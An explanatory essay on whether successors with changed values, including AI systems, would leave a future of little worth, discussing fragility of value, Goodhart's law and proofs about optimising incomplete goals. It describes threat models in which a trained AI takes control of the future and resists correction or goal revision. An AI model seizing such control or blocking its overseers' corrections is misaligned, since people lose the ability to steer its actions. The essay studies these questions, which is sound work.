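# Do changed successors lose the value their predecessors cared about? How to judge the argument

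## The claim, the three kinds of successor, and the test

Some people who write about the long-term future argue that our successors will hold values different from ours, so a future in their hands will be worth little. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have developed this argument in the most detail, because many of them expect machines to take over power that people now hold, but it also applies to children and evolved descendants. The best-known reply is that the argument proves too much, because the same reasoning would imply that a future shaped by our own grandchildren will be worth little, which hardly anyone believes.

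A mother who cares about kindness to strangers wonders whether her daughter will care about it too once she is grown and runs the household. A biologist watches apes share food with newcomers and wonders whether their descendants will still do so in a million years. A company builds an AI system, rewards it for treating users well, and wonders how it will treat people once nobody can correct it.

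The *originator* is the person, generation, process or developer that a successor comes from. The *successor* is whoever or whatever comes after the originator, by birth, evolution or training, and takes over its power to shape the future. A *departure* is any difference between the successor's values and the originator's, good or bad. If a daughter cares more about animals than her mother does, that is a departure, and possibly a good one. A departure is a *loss* only if it makes the future worse by some stated standard.

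Whether value has been lost can depend on the standard used to judge it. Suppose a grandmother keeps the Sabbath and her grandson does not. Something of value is lost if we judge by her current religious values, but perhaps nothing is if we judge by how well the family's members live. A third standard is her *values on reflection*, meaning what she would value after learning more and thinking longer, by methods she accepts. The answer then depends on where her thinking would lead, which she may not know.

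Even Yudkowsky (2009), the writer most closely associated with the bleak view, distinguishes departure from loss. In *Value is Fragile*, he has no objection to a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures and projects he could not understand. He calls that the future in which things go right. He fears a dull and pointless future.

### How successors come about

Human children start with bodies and brains much like their parents', and upbringing and culture then shape much of the rest. Parents praise and scold, friends and schools teach other values, and eventually the child argues back. Some of the resulting changes happen for reasons the older generation would accept if it heard them out. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, gives the example of Aristotle, who on a hopeful reading of history would have come to share our view of slavery after a long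 enough conversation. Other changes, called *value drift*, come from competition, accident or new technology, without anyone choosing them or reasoning their way to them.

Natural selection involves no teaching. Individuals vary, their offspring inherit some of the variation, and traits that help individuals leave more offspring become more common. What an animal wants matters only through its effect on the number of descendants. A liking that once went along with leaving more descendants may no longer do so when the surroundings change. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, repeats the usual examples of ice cream, sex with contraception, and sucralose, a sweetener that triggers the taste for sugar but supplies almost no energy. Natural selection has no values of its own, so writers who treat it as the originator are comparing what it selected for, which was leaving descendants,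 with what the resulting animals want, whereas those who treat an earlier generation as the originator can compare real likings on both sides.

To train an AI system, developers start with a program that contains a very large number of adjustable numbers. They give it examples or tasks, score what it produces, and shift the numbers slightly in the direction that would have raised the score. After enough rounds, the system does well on tasks like those it trained on. But nobody has written its aims into it, and the scores depend only on what it did, so how it will behave in unfamiliar circumstances is uncertain. Researchers call an AI system *aligned* if it has the aims its makers or users want it to have.

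In one respect, AI training is closer to breeding than to life in the wild. Maarten Boudry makes this comparison in his essay *The Selfish Machine*, which a reader quoted in the discussion of Hanson's post. Breeders made most dogs meek by keeping aggressive ones from reproducing, and AI companies likewise decide which systems to build and release. Boudry was writing about GPT-4-generation systems, and his comparison holds as long as people keep that control. Because dogs were selected by people with a purpose, a classification of successors by origin should allow for cases that combine selection with human purpose.

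### Can, probably will, necessarily will

The claim that successors lose what their originators cared about may mean that they can, that they probably will, or that they necessarily will. Hardly anyone disputes that they can, since one clear case proves it and some children of decent parents have become tyrants. That possibility may justify some care, but it does not show that the future is likely to be worth little.

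The claim at the other extreme is that changed successors necessarily lose the value their predecessors cared about. A single harmless successor refutes it. Suppose a daughter grows up with different politics, religion and tastes, and her mother, judging by a standard she stated beforehand, finds the world no worse for it. The daughter has changed without any loss by that standard, so change does not always bring loss.

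The same daughter barely weakens the claim that successors will probably lose what their predecessors cared about. Suppose any given generation has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of losing nearly all of it. One harmless generation would then be unlikely, but the claim could still be true. Three in a row would have a one-in-8,000 chance if generations were independent, which would make the nineteen-in-twenty figure very hard to defend. But generations of a family share genes, a language and years of each other's company, so whatever kept one harmless probably helped with the next. A long run of decent grandchildren is therefore good evidence about grandchildren, but weaker evidence about successors that don't share these things.

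The leading defenders make a claim about probability, though their wording sometimes sounds stronger. The central sentence of *Value is Fragile* says that any future without "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals will contain almost nothing of worth. Yudkowsky later puts this at "very high probability", and he grants that some single changes to human values would not destroy everything. His claim also applies only where the inheritance has broken, and a child who grew up among people has not obviously broken it. Hanson's title states the strongest version of the claim as a question. The book he was answering, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is slightly more guarded than that. A passage Hanson quotes calls it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences will be aligned with ours.

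### The skeleton of the argument

Without its examples, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Successors will differ from their originators in what they value.
2. Differences in values matter greatly: a future shaped by different values keeps little of its worth.
3. So a future in the hands of successors will be worth little.

The first premise is easy to grant if any difference counts, since no daughter values exactly what her mother does, and the second is easy to grant if the difference is huge, as it would be with a successor that delighted in cruelty. But the conclusion follows only if differences of the same size make both premises true, so it isn't enough to establish the first for small differences and the second for large ones. Defenders therefore argue that small differences are ruinous too, at least when a powerful successor pursues its values to the limit. This thesis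 is called the *fragility of value*, and the argument depends mostly on it.

The three lines also leave out power, and a successor with dreadful values but no influence ruins nothing. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, includes power in her outline of the AI version, which she wrote to list the argument's gaps. In her outline, superhuman AI systems, if anyone builds them, are likely to pursue goals; those goals will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe; and systems with such goals would be able to take control of the future from people. Each uncertain step makes the conclusion less secure. If each of the three has a four-in-five chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is just over one half.

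Grace also observes that people's values probably differ even after any amount of reflection. If so, "human values" refers to a range, and proving that a successor won't exactly match one set of values within it doesn't prove that the outcome will be disastrous. How much difference is acceptable is a matter of degree, and nobody has established a limit.

### The reply, and Gaunilo's island

The reply replaces the feared successor with an ordinary grandchild. Grandchildren have different values from their grandparents, and in time they gain the power to shape the future. If differences in values matter greatly, a future they control will be worth little. Almost nobody believes this, and most people think they have good grounds for rejecting it. So something in the argument is wrong, and until someone repairs it, the argument cannot show that any other successor will ruin the future either.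 This is the *proves-too-much test*, which checks whether the same reasoning would also establish something we have good grounds to reject. The grandchild is the *comparison case*, a successor we have already judged. In *Proving Too Much*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2013) gives a simpler example, in which a believer tells an atheist that atheism is untenable because nobody can disprove God. Alexander answers that by this reasoning nobody may disbelieve in Bigfoot.

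The classic model, nine centuries older, is the attempt by Anselm of Canterbury (1033–1109) to prove in his *Proslogion* that God exists. On the usual reading, he defines God as that than which nothing greater can be thought. Even someone who denies God understands those words, so God exists at least in that person's understanding. But existing in reality is greater than existing only in the understanding. If God existed only in the understanding, we could think of something greater, the same being existing in reality as well, which would contradict the definition. Anselm concludes that God exists in reality.

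Another monk, Gaunilo, applied the same steps to an island in *Gaunilo's Reply on Behalf of the Fool*. His version goes as follows. People tell of a Lost Island that is richer and more delightful than every other land. We understand the story, so the island exists in our understanding. It is more excellent to exist in reality too, so if the island did not, any real land would surpass it. The island must therefore exist in reality. Gaunilo says that if a man offered him this as a proof, he would think the man was joking, or else wonder which of them was the greater fool.

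Speaks (2005), in *Gaunilo's reply to Anselm*, compares the two arguments line by line and finds them logically identical. He points out that a reader who accepts the parallel knows that Anselm's proof fails somewhere, but not where. Anyone who still trusts the proof has to find a difference between God and the island that saves Anselm's argument but not Gaunilo's. They might argue, for example, that "the greatest possible island" is incoherent, while "the greatest possible being" is not.

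Anselm himself replied differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anselm of Canterbury*, he denied having used the premise that makes the proof vulnerable, the general principle that a thing is greater when it exists in reality. He said the proof relies on a special feature of the greatest thinkable being: anything that could fail to exist would already fall short of it. Scholars disagree about whether this is a real answer, and Nicholas Wolterstorff holds that Anselm knew he had none. Defenders of the successor argument can reply in the same way. They can deny having claimed that any difference in values is ruinous, and say that their premise concerns successors cut off from human inheritance, which grandchildren are not. Whether this reply works depends on what they wrote and on whether the narrower premise is true.

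An objector should also decide what the charge of proving too much means. Mizrahi's *On Proving Too Much* separates three meanings. An absurd parallel conclusion shows that a premise is false if the form of the reasoning is valid, or that the form is invalid if the premises are true. Or the objector may mean only that the premises give inconclusive support. In the case of grandchildren, the objector could claim that the second premise is false as it stands, or more modestly that a difference in values is not by itself enough reason for despair. The modest claim is easier to defend, and it leaves open the possibility that some successors are dangerous for a further reason.

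### Who has argued what

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the main advocate of the fragility of value. The economist Robin Hanson, whose blog first published many of Yudkowsky's essays (Miller, *Review of RATIONALITY*), argues that Yudkowsky's reasoning also covers any human descendants whom selection or training has changed. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith takes the parallel further than either of them, extending it to other living people and to one's own later self, though he does not endorse where it leads. He also argues that Hanson's parallel is less comforting than it seems, because if our descendants really were going to become worthless by our standards, anyone who cares about the future would have a reason to seek more control over it.

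To judge the argument, we first have to decide whose values we are using to measure the loss. Until then, we can say only that successors differ from their predecessors, not that anything of value has been lost. We then need to write out the case for fragility premise by premise, to see which premises a grandchild satisfies. Several premises are factual claims about what evolution did to our own wants, how AI models turn out after training, and how far human generations have moved from their ancestors. Once we have those facts, we can run the test on every kind of successor and, where the argument fails, ask what it is missing or whether the comparison itself was at fault. Even if the bleak argument failed completely, we would still have to ask whether a successor that does not share our aims could make a future as good as one that does.

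## First decide by whose values the loss is measured

In 1379 William of Wykeham, Bishop of Winchester, founded New College, Oxford. He cared about education, but above all he wanted people to pray for his soul in purgatory. If its income failed, the college was to keep only its ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers. The college now has one chaplain, and Wykeham gets two prayers a year. Gwern's *The Narrowing Circle* takes the story from the biologist Richard Dawkins, a fellow of the college, who admits to a twinge of guilt about the broken trust.

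Wykeham is the originator, and the fellows who control his endowment are his successors. By his *present values*, the ones he held when he founded the college, they have abandoned most of what he paid for. By his values on reflection, the answer depends on what he would have concluded. If he had come to believe that there is no purgatory, he would have had no use for the prayers and might have been pleased that his money teaches students. If he had heard every argument and kept his faith, he would still count the missing prayers as a terrible loss.

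By the *successors' own values*, hardly anything has gone wrong. Dawkins feels only a twinge, and he finds the choir's music magical. An *impartial standard* gives no extra weight to a value because the originator or the successor holds it. One candidate is how well everyone's life goes. By that standard, the missing prayers hurt nobody if purgatory doesn't exist, but if it does, Wykeham may still be suffering there. Philosophers disagree about whether any impartial standard is correct, and if so, which one.

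An argument can go wrong by changing standards partway. It is easy to show that our successors will depart from what we want now, and everyone agrees that a worthless future would be terrible. But if "worthless" means worthless by an impartial standard, the fact that our successors depart from what we want now is not by itself evidence that their future will be worthless.

Even present values are hard to pin down, because we can describe them narrowly or broadly. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson raised this difficulty with Grace. Someone who loves a particular song may not mind if it disappears, as long as people still like hip hop. They may not mind losing hip hop as long as people like music, or losing music as long as people enjoy something else that is complex and takes skill. Hanson said it bothered him that he had no principle for deciding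 where to stop. Grace answered that you have a reason to preserve whatever you value. That may be true, but it doesn't settle how to describe what you value. Every grandchild brings a loss if the description is narrow enough, and almost no successor does if it is broad enough, so both sides should agree on a description before they look at the successor.

Some apparent departures from a predecessor's values are disagreements about facts. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis, who thinks the English put witches to death three hundred years before him and have since stopped mainly because they no longer believe in witches. If we thought some of our neighbours had sold themselves to the devil and were using his powers to kill people, Lewis argues, we would want to execute them too. A judge of that earlier time who learned that there are no witches would stop hanging people for witchcraft without any change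 in his deeper values.

### What Aristotle would have thought

Hanson supports leaving our descendants free by pointing out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix the values of later people to keep them Greek. Carlsmith replies that our being glad shows nothing. Almost anyone who would keep their values on reflection is glad that the process that created them did not create someone with different values instead. He imagines that by some horrible mistake we bring about a future full of beings who want as much suffering as possible. They too would be glad that we hadn't exerted more control, because more control would have meant less suffering.

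Good and bad successors alike tend to approve of how they came about, so their approval is weak evidence that they are good. Suppose that good successors approve 99 times in 100, and terrible ones 98 times in 100. Learning that a successor approves then multiplies the odds that it is good by 99/98, or about 1.01. For the same reason, the successors' own values make a poor standard of loss. By that standard, neither grandchildren nor suffering-maximisers would count as a loss, so anyone who defends grandchildren this way must also defend suffering-maximisers.

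Carlsmith's better question is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they did not make our values more Greek. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery in his *Politics* by arguing that some people are slaves by nature, partly because they lack the capacity to deliberate. On the hopeful reading of history, a long enough conversation would have changed his mind. If so, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

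The question is about reasons, so imagining that Aristotle would get used to us doesn't settle it. In another conversation that Lantz paraphrases, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests that Plato, brought to the present, might be disoriented at first but would find our world ordinary after a decade. Perhaps he would, but people can also get used to very bad societies. Aristotle lived his whole life among slaves, and habit may explain some of his approval of slavery. A fair test would give him evidence about the people he took for natural slaves, arguments from premises he accepts, and a chance to reply.

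Hanson doubts that this kind of conversation has influenced history much. In Lantz's paraphrase, he told the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that argument is a relatively weak cause of changes in values, and that the world changes, people's attitudes change with it, and most of us go along. Mowshowitz thought that most people from the past would, on reflection, endorse most of our values, giving slavery as an example. Hanson listed things they would mind: we have stopped worshipping their gods, we talk back to our elders, we care more about romance and less about duty to family, and we are more self-indulgent. Mowshowitz answered that many of the old attitudes had served prosperity and social order. He said people worshipped Apollo partly for practical benefits, and would be content to stop if they saw that the benefits no longer depended on Apollo. Hanson replied that people's attitudes to marriage,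 nation and war did not feel to them like mere means to an end.

Hanson and Mowshowitz are partly discussing different questions. Hanson's claim is about what caused the changes, and Mowshowitz's is about whether the people of the past would accept them after thinking. Even if nobody argued for a change when it happened, Aristotle might still accept it once he heard the arguments. But the cause matters for prediction. If reasoning had produced most past changes, we could expect our ancestors to endorse many of them, and ourselves to endorse many of the changes still to come. If wealth and competition produced them, any agreement with our ancestors' considered views is partly luck, and future changes may not agree with ours.

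Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be on reflection. He adds that if Hanson is right, following the Greeks' example means accepting a future that would horrify us even if we fully understood it.

Nobody can hold the conversation with Aristotle, and the answer probably differs from one value to another. It is easier to imagine him giving up natural slavery, which rested partly on a false belief about people, than the duties of children to parents. Still, the originator's values on reflection seem the fairest standard for judging the bleak argument. By present values, everything our successors learn about right and wrong that we don't already accept counts as a loss. Nearly any change is acceptable by the successors' own values, and we can't use an impartial standard until the two sides agree on one. The drawback of using values on reflection is that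 we often won't know the verdict, and then we should admit it.

### Drift looks like progress from where we stand

Many people take comfort in what they see as improvement over the course of history. Holden Karnofsky once urged his readers to make ethical choices that would look better in hindsight, after much moral progress. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* he reports a common objection that later people will judge us harshly, as we judge our ancestors, only because values change at random.

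A hypothetical example shows why a feeling of progress is weak evidence against this objection. The example represents a society's values as a direction in a space with very many dimensions, and measures the agreement between two societies by the cosine of the angle between their directions. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Each generation turns 10 degrees away from its parents, always in a new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, and no turn is better than any other.

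If **v**ₙ is the direction of generation *n*, and **u** is the fresh direction in which the next generation turns, then

**v**ₙ₊₁ = cos(10°) **v**ₙ + sin(10°) **u**

Because **u** is at right angles to the first generation's values, it adds nothing to the agreement with them, so each turn multiplies that agreement by cos(10°), or about 0.985. After *n* generations the agreement is cos(10°)ⁿ, which is about 0.86 after 10 generations and 0.47 after 50. If every generation had turned the same way, ten turns would have added up to 100 degrees, and the agreement would be slightly negative.

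Now let three generations judge history by their own values:

| Judge | Generation 0 | Generation 40 | Generation 50 | Generation 60 | Generation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 0 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Generation 50 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Generation 100 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

Judging by their own values, the people of generation 50 see a long climb from 0.47 to their own perfect score, then an equally long fall. They might congratulate themselves on their ancestors' progress and dread what their descendants will do with it. The people of generation 100 would see that fall as part of the climb. Each generation sees progress behind it and decline ahead, even though values have only drifted.

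The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) gives the general reason in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* If you accept the mainstream moral views of your own time, you will naturally find them closer to correct than earlier ones. He adds that the perennial complaint about "kids these days" complicates this. Some of that complaint fits the example, since an old man formed by generation 50 sees the young as the start of the decline. But the Greeks also told of a golden age in the remote past, which the example does not predict, so people evidently don't always rate the past by how closely it agrees with them.

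The example doesn't show that real values drift in this way, and the 10 degrees are arbitrary. An agreement of 0.47 also doesn't mean that the future keeps 47 per cent of its worth. The two sides dispute how much worth the future keeps at a given level of disagreement.

### What would separate progress from drift

Yudkowsky observes in *Whither Moral Progress?* that examples of moral progress are easy to find. It is harder to show that values move in a direction rather than wander, and to explain what moves them.

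Schwitzgebel describes a survey that could help. He imagines scoring a culture's values on 26 features, such as how much it values racial equality, each from −1 to +1. Suppose the morally correct setting for one feature is +0.8, and that societies tend to find it. Societies that start near +0.8 should stay close or return if they stray, and those that start at −0.6 should move towards +0.8 over the centuries, with setbacks. If values only wander, no setting should be hard to leave, and trends should be temporary and run in both directions. To tell which is happening, researchers would have to compare many cultures over centuries or even millennia, which Schwitzgebel admits would be difficult to do well.

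We need to compare cultures because a single culture can keep changing in one direction for a long time through inertia alone. In the constructed example, two peoples who separated 25 generations ago have made 50 turns between them, so their agreement would have fallen to 0.47 and would still be falling. If peoples with no contact grew more alike, drift alone could not easily explain it.

But they might converge for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. After Schwitzgebel published his outline, François Kammerer pointed out to him that capitalism might come to dominate everywhere, which would give history a direction without making it better.

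The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that human values have become more liberal over history, and that the best explanation is that liberalism is objectively correct. Scott Alexander replies in *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) with a dialogue between two invented characters. One of them, Berenice, says that people all over the world have also taken to wearing ties, because they copied one another, just as India's parliament owes something to Britain's. She adds that Western countries spent the centuries after 1450 taking colonies, so an observer in 1750 who reasoned from the trend would have concluded that colonialism was objectively right.

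Berenice also borrows Hanson's rival explanation that wealth changes values. Richer nations tend to hold more of the values Huemer wants to explain. Nations move towards those values as they get richer, and unusual jumps in wealth bring unusual jumps in values. Huemer replied that natural selection had no opportunity to produce a gene that makes people liberal only in rich societies, because nearly everyone who ever lived was poor. Hanson answers in *Testing Moral Progress* that nobody can yet trace the whole path from genes to values in different cultures, so a missing step counts against every theory. He suggests that wealth lets us return to the values of foragers because it reduces the fear that turned foragers into farmers.

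Hanson's answer deals with Huemer's objection, but it doesn't establish the story about foragers, and such stories are easy to make up. Berenice suggests that better sanitation made people worry less about sexual purity and about strangers, who might carry disease. The other character, Achitophel, says he could equally tell a story in which crowding and new plagues made people obsessed with purity. An explanation that would have fitted whichever way values moved does little to show why they moved as they did.

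The two theories do differ about what happens when a rich society becomes poor. If wealth sustains liberal values, they should fade with it, and Berenice expects the old morality to return almost at once after a collapse. If people hold liberal values because they have seen that they are true, more of those values should survive. Even this test needs care, since desperate people may do things they still believe are wrong.

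Wealth might also produce a change that poorer ancestors would have welcomed. Berenice predicts that once somebody invents a good artificial burger, we will suddenly discover a respect for animal rights. An old farmer might then say that he never liked the slaughter but had to make a living. His values on reflection would favour the change, even though the artificial burger caused it. Berenice allows that one kind of value, perhaps compassion, may always have been the one that would win if all else were equal, which it never was before.

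Gwern questions the evidence for an expanding circle of moral concern, the idea popularised by the philosopher Peter Singer that concern spreads from the family to the nation, to humanity and finally to animals. Gwern argues that the circle has also shrunk. Ancient people had many duties to gods, ancestors and the dead, most of which modern people have dropped. Modern people have dug up thousands of Egyptian mummies and used them as fuel, medicine and paint. In parts of northern Europe, judicial torture arrived with Roman rule, disappeared afterwards, returned with the revival of Roman law and then disappeared again. If we leave out such cases, the circle can seem to have grown when it has only shifted.

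Gwern thinks the expanding circle gets its good record from replies such as "the gods don't exist" and "the dead can't mind." When we narrow the circle, we say that whatever is now outside never counted. But he can't treat every narrowing as a moral failure. *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, a later forum post that takes up his essay, points out that people can extend concern too far, perhaps to things that have no welfare or interests. They can also make progress by giving less weight to sacred objects or to the tribe. To tell progress from drift, we therefore have to look at the reason for each change rather than count who is inside the circle.

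Lewis offers a way to examine those reasons one change at a time. In a passage quoted in LitCharts' study guide to *The Abolition of Man*, he compares Confucius's rule not to do to others what you would not like done to you with the Christian rule to do as you would be done by. He calls the Christian rule "a real moral advance" because anyone who accepted the older rule would recognise it as an extension of the same principle. A mere innovation gives people who hold the older view no reason to accept it.

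This comes close to asking about the originator's values on reflection, but it is easier to apply because we only have to follow one step of reasoning. Suppose Aristotle accepts that it is wrong to own people who can govern themselves, and then learns that the people he called natural slaves can do so. By his own principle, he has a reason to give up owning them. An originator would rarely have such a reason to accept a random change in values. But two people can accept the same principle and disagree about what extends it. A follower of Confucius might think that a duty to help strangers is separate from a duty not to harm them, rather than an extension of it.

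### When one generation can fix all the rest

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), Lewis worried mainly about power. Each generation has some power over the next, but each also rebels against what its parents taught it. He thought educators before his time had mostly failed to achieve what they planned. John Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no inclination for poetry, and Lewis was grateful that real mothers, nurses and children were stubborn enough to defeat such schemes.

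Lewis imagines that people in one age learn, through eugenics and scientific education, to make their descendants whatever they please. He argues that everyone born later would be weaker, however wonderful their machines, because their predecessors would have decided in advance how they would use those machines. Even within that age, a few hundred planners might hold this power over billions of people.

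He also thinks the planners would have no way to choose well. Earlier teachers passed on a morality that they believed bound them too. The planners would see a sense of duty as one more thing they could produce or leave out, so they could not use it to decide which to do. He says they would end up following whichever of their impulses was strongest. Unlike the worry about power, this part of the case depends on his view that all value judgements come from one traditional morality, which he calls the *Tao*. People who think we can find reasons for our values elsewhere will reject it.

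Carlsmith, who takes the danger of a worthless future seriously, agrees that we can prevent one without fixing our particular values now. We would want to leave room for changes we would endorse on reflection. If Aristotle had had the power Lewis describes and had used it to keep people's values Greek, his descendants would have been glad to have been made that way, and none of them could have told him he was wrong about slavery.

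## Write out the argument that small differences destroy most value

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines minds that have almost all of our values but lack one. The first never gets bored, so it finds the best experience it can and replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time. The second knows which feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend when it hasn't. The third makes real discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure the third mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

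Yudkowsky argues that any intelligent mind has some reason to try new things, since it might find something better. But once further searching is no longer worthwhile, a mind that wants only the best result will repeat the best thing it has found. Even a very intelligent mind would not see this as a waste of time, because it would be making no mistake by its own standards. On his view, our wish for a steady supply of novelty for its own sake is a quirk of human evolution. A mind without that wish has no reason to acquire it, and if nobody else has it either, nobody will try to bring it back.

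Each of these minds lacks something altogether. Successors may well differ from us more mildly, for example by getting bored half as easily as we do, which is less frightening. We need the whole argument to judge whether milder differences are also ruinous.

### The premises

Measured by the originator's values on reflection, the argument runs as follows:

1. A good future has many parts, such as happiness, variety, knowledge and love.
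2. A changed successor will leave out at least one of these parts or give it the wrong weight.
3. The successor will control most of what happens, and nobody will be able to correct it.
4. It will optimise the future very hard for its own single set of values.
5. Under such optimisation, whatever the successor leaves out or underrates will shrink to almost nothing.
6. A future with almost nothing of one part is worth almost nothing, however much it has of the others.
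7. So the future will be worth little.

The premise about hard optimisation is easy to miss because Yudkowsky's central sentence doesn't mention it. But he assumes it in his examples, such as the mind that never gets bored and fills everything it can reach with one experience. A gardener who likes only roses will leave most of the daisies alone if she gardens for an hour on Sundays, but she would soon replace them all if she had the whole county, a tireless workforce and no other wishes.

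Yudkowsky grants that not every change would be ruinous, so a defender of the argument also has to show that the successor lacks one of the essential parts. Checking whether all seven steps apply to other human beings is part of the test itself.

### How a good guide fails at the extreme

The claim that neglected things shrink to almost nothing draws on Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens. In one of them, *extremal Goodhart*, the correlation between a measure and the thing it stands for breaks down under extreme optimisation. Here the successor's values are the measure, and the originator's values are what they stand for.

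Suppose an originator and a successor agree about 9,999 of every 10,000 possible futures. The originator thinks the remaining one is worthless, and the successor thinks it is the best of all. If the successor looks at ten futures at random and picks its favourite, it has about a 0.1 per cent chance of picking a worthless one, so the originator could happily let it choose. If the successor looks at 10,000 futures, the chance rises to 63 per cent, and at 100,000 it is above 99.99 per cent. Neither side's values have changed, but a successor that looks at more futures is more likely to find one they disagree about, and it will pick that one because it likes it best.

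The example assumes that the rare disagreements are enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that this assumption matters a great deal. They study the *tail* of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. Adult height has a light tail because nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, while wealth has a heavy tail because some people are many thousands of times as rich as the average person.

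*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines whether a higher score on the measure still goes with more of the goal among the highest-scoring options, as that group shrinks. As the tail of the discrepancy gets heavier compared with the tail of the goal, the link fades until further optimisation is useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the *weak* form of Goodhart's law. In the *strong* form, the discrepancy's tail is heavier still, and higher scores go with less of the goal, so further optimisation does harm.

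Earlier proofs assumed that the discrepancy is independent of how good an option really is. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. It finds that doing so does not change the kind of effect when the goal and the discrepancy both have light tails. It also gives an example in which only the discrepancy has a heavy tail and over-optimisation does occur. A defender of the fragility thesis therefore needs to show that some errors in the successor's values are very large, and that the successor can find the futures where they occur.

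There is also a kind of small difference that can't ruin anything. Suppose that originator and successor score every possible future on the same scale, and their scores never differ by more than ε. Let *U* be the originator's score, *V* the successor's, *x* the successor's favourite future and *y* the originator's. Then

*U*(*x*) ≥ *V*(*x*) − ε ≥ *V*(*y*) − ε ≥ *U*(*y*) − 2ε

The middle step holds because the successor likes *x* at least as much as *y*. Suppose the predecessor and successor score futures from 0 to 100, and their scores for a future never differ by more than 2 points. Then the successor's favourite future is at most 4 points worse than the best one by the predecessor's scores, however hard the successor searches. So "small" in the fragility thesis has to mean something else, such as that the two agree in nearly every case but disagree widely in a few.

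### What happens to the things left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about goals that omit some of what a person values. In its model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so a state *s* is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person can change the world only through a robot, and gives it a goal that mentions fewer than *L* attributes. The robot then keeps improving the world, as measured by that goal, as far as it can.

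If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the robot's goal doesn't include ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the goal does include, so the state wouldn't be final. The robot destroys things because it has another use for the resources, not because it dislikes them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this need not be bad, since the floor may be high enough to live with.

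Their main theorem concerns when it is bad. Let *U* be the person's true utility, and pick any level *u*, however low. Consider the states that are possible and at least that good:

{*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*}

If this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every *u*, then pursuing any incomplete goal eventually brings the person's utility down to *u* or lower, provided that something the goal leaves out can fall low enough. If the set is not compact for some *u*, this guarantee fails. Loosely, compactness means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are part of one set of conditions that ensures compactness. As an attribute increases, the person gains less utility from the resources needed to increase it further, and this gain eventually approaches zero.

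The condition about floors matters a great deal because things may get very much worse before they reach the floor if the robot's goal leaves out suffering, whereas the worst result of leaving out cathedrals is having none.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends things to its users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. The designers measure only revenue and engagement. Optimising those two raises true utility at first and then lowers it, and the same happens with any other pair.

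But if we add that no attribute can fall below zero, the users don't lose everything. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each attribute. A system that maximises revenue plus engagement gives those two about 7.1 each and leaves nothing for the other two. The total is 14.1, or 71 per cent of the best, though that may be worse than what the site had before.

The result also depends on the person giving the robot one goal and never changing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can do better by revising the goal at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes that currently matter most to them. If the robot doesn't waste resources, every short step then makes things better. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and doesn't stop them from revising its goal. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that nobody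 can correct the successor.

### One example with two kinds of value

Suppose a future has 100 units of resources to divide between happiness, *a*, and variety, *b*, and its worth is √(*ab*). The best choice is 50 of each, which gives √2,500 = 50. The table compares successors that pursue other aims. Its last column shows what the same choices are worth if we add *a* and *b* instead of multiplying them.

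| What the successor maximises | Its choice of *a* and *b* | Worth if value is √(*ab*) | Worth if value is √*a* + √*b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The originator's own values | 50 and 50 | 50 (100%) | 14.1 (100%) |
| *a*^0.8 × *b*^0.2 | 80 and 20 | 40 (80%) | 13.4 (95%) |
| 0.8*a* + 0.2*b* | 100 and 0 | 0 (0%) | 10 (71%) |
| *a* alone | 100 and 0 | 0 (0%) | 10 (71%) |

Two of these successors give happiness a weight of 0.8 and variety a weight of 0.2. The one that multiplies keeps some variety, because without it happiness would count for nothing. The one that adds gains 0.8 and loses 0.2 every time it moves a unit from variety to happiness, so it moves every unit. It would do the same with weights of 0.51 and 0.49. So we can't tell how much value will survive just from knowing that a successor cares about everything we care about and how heavily it weights each thing.

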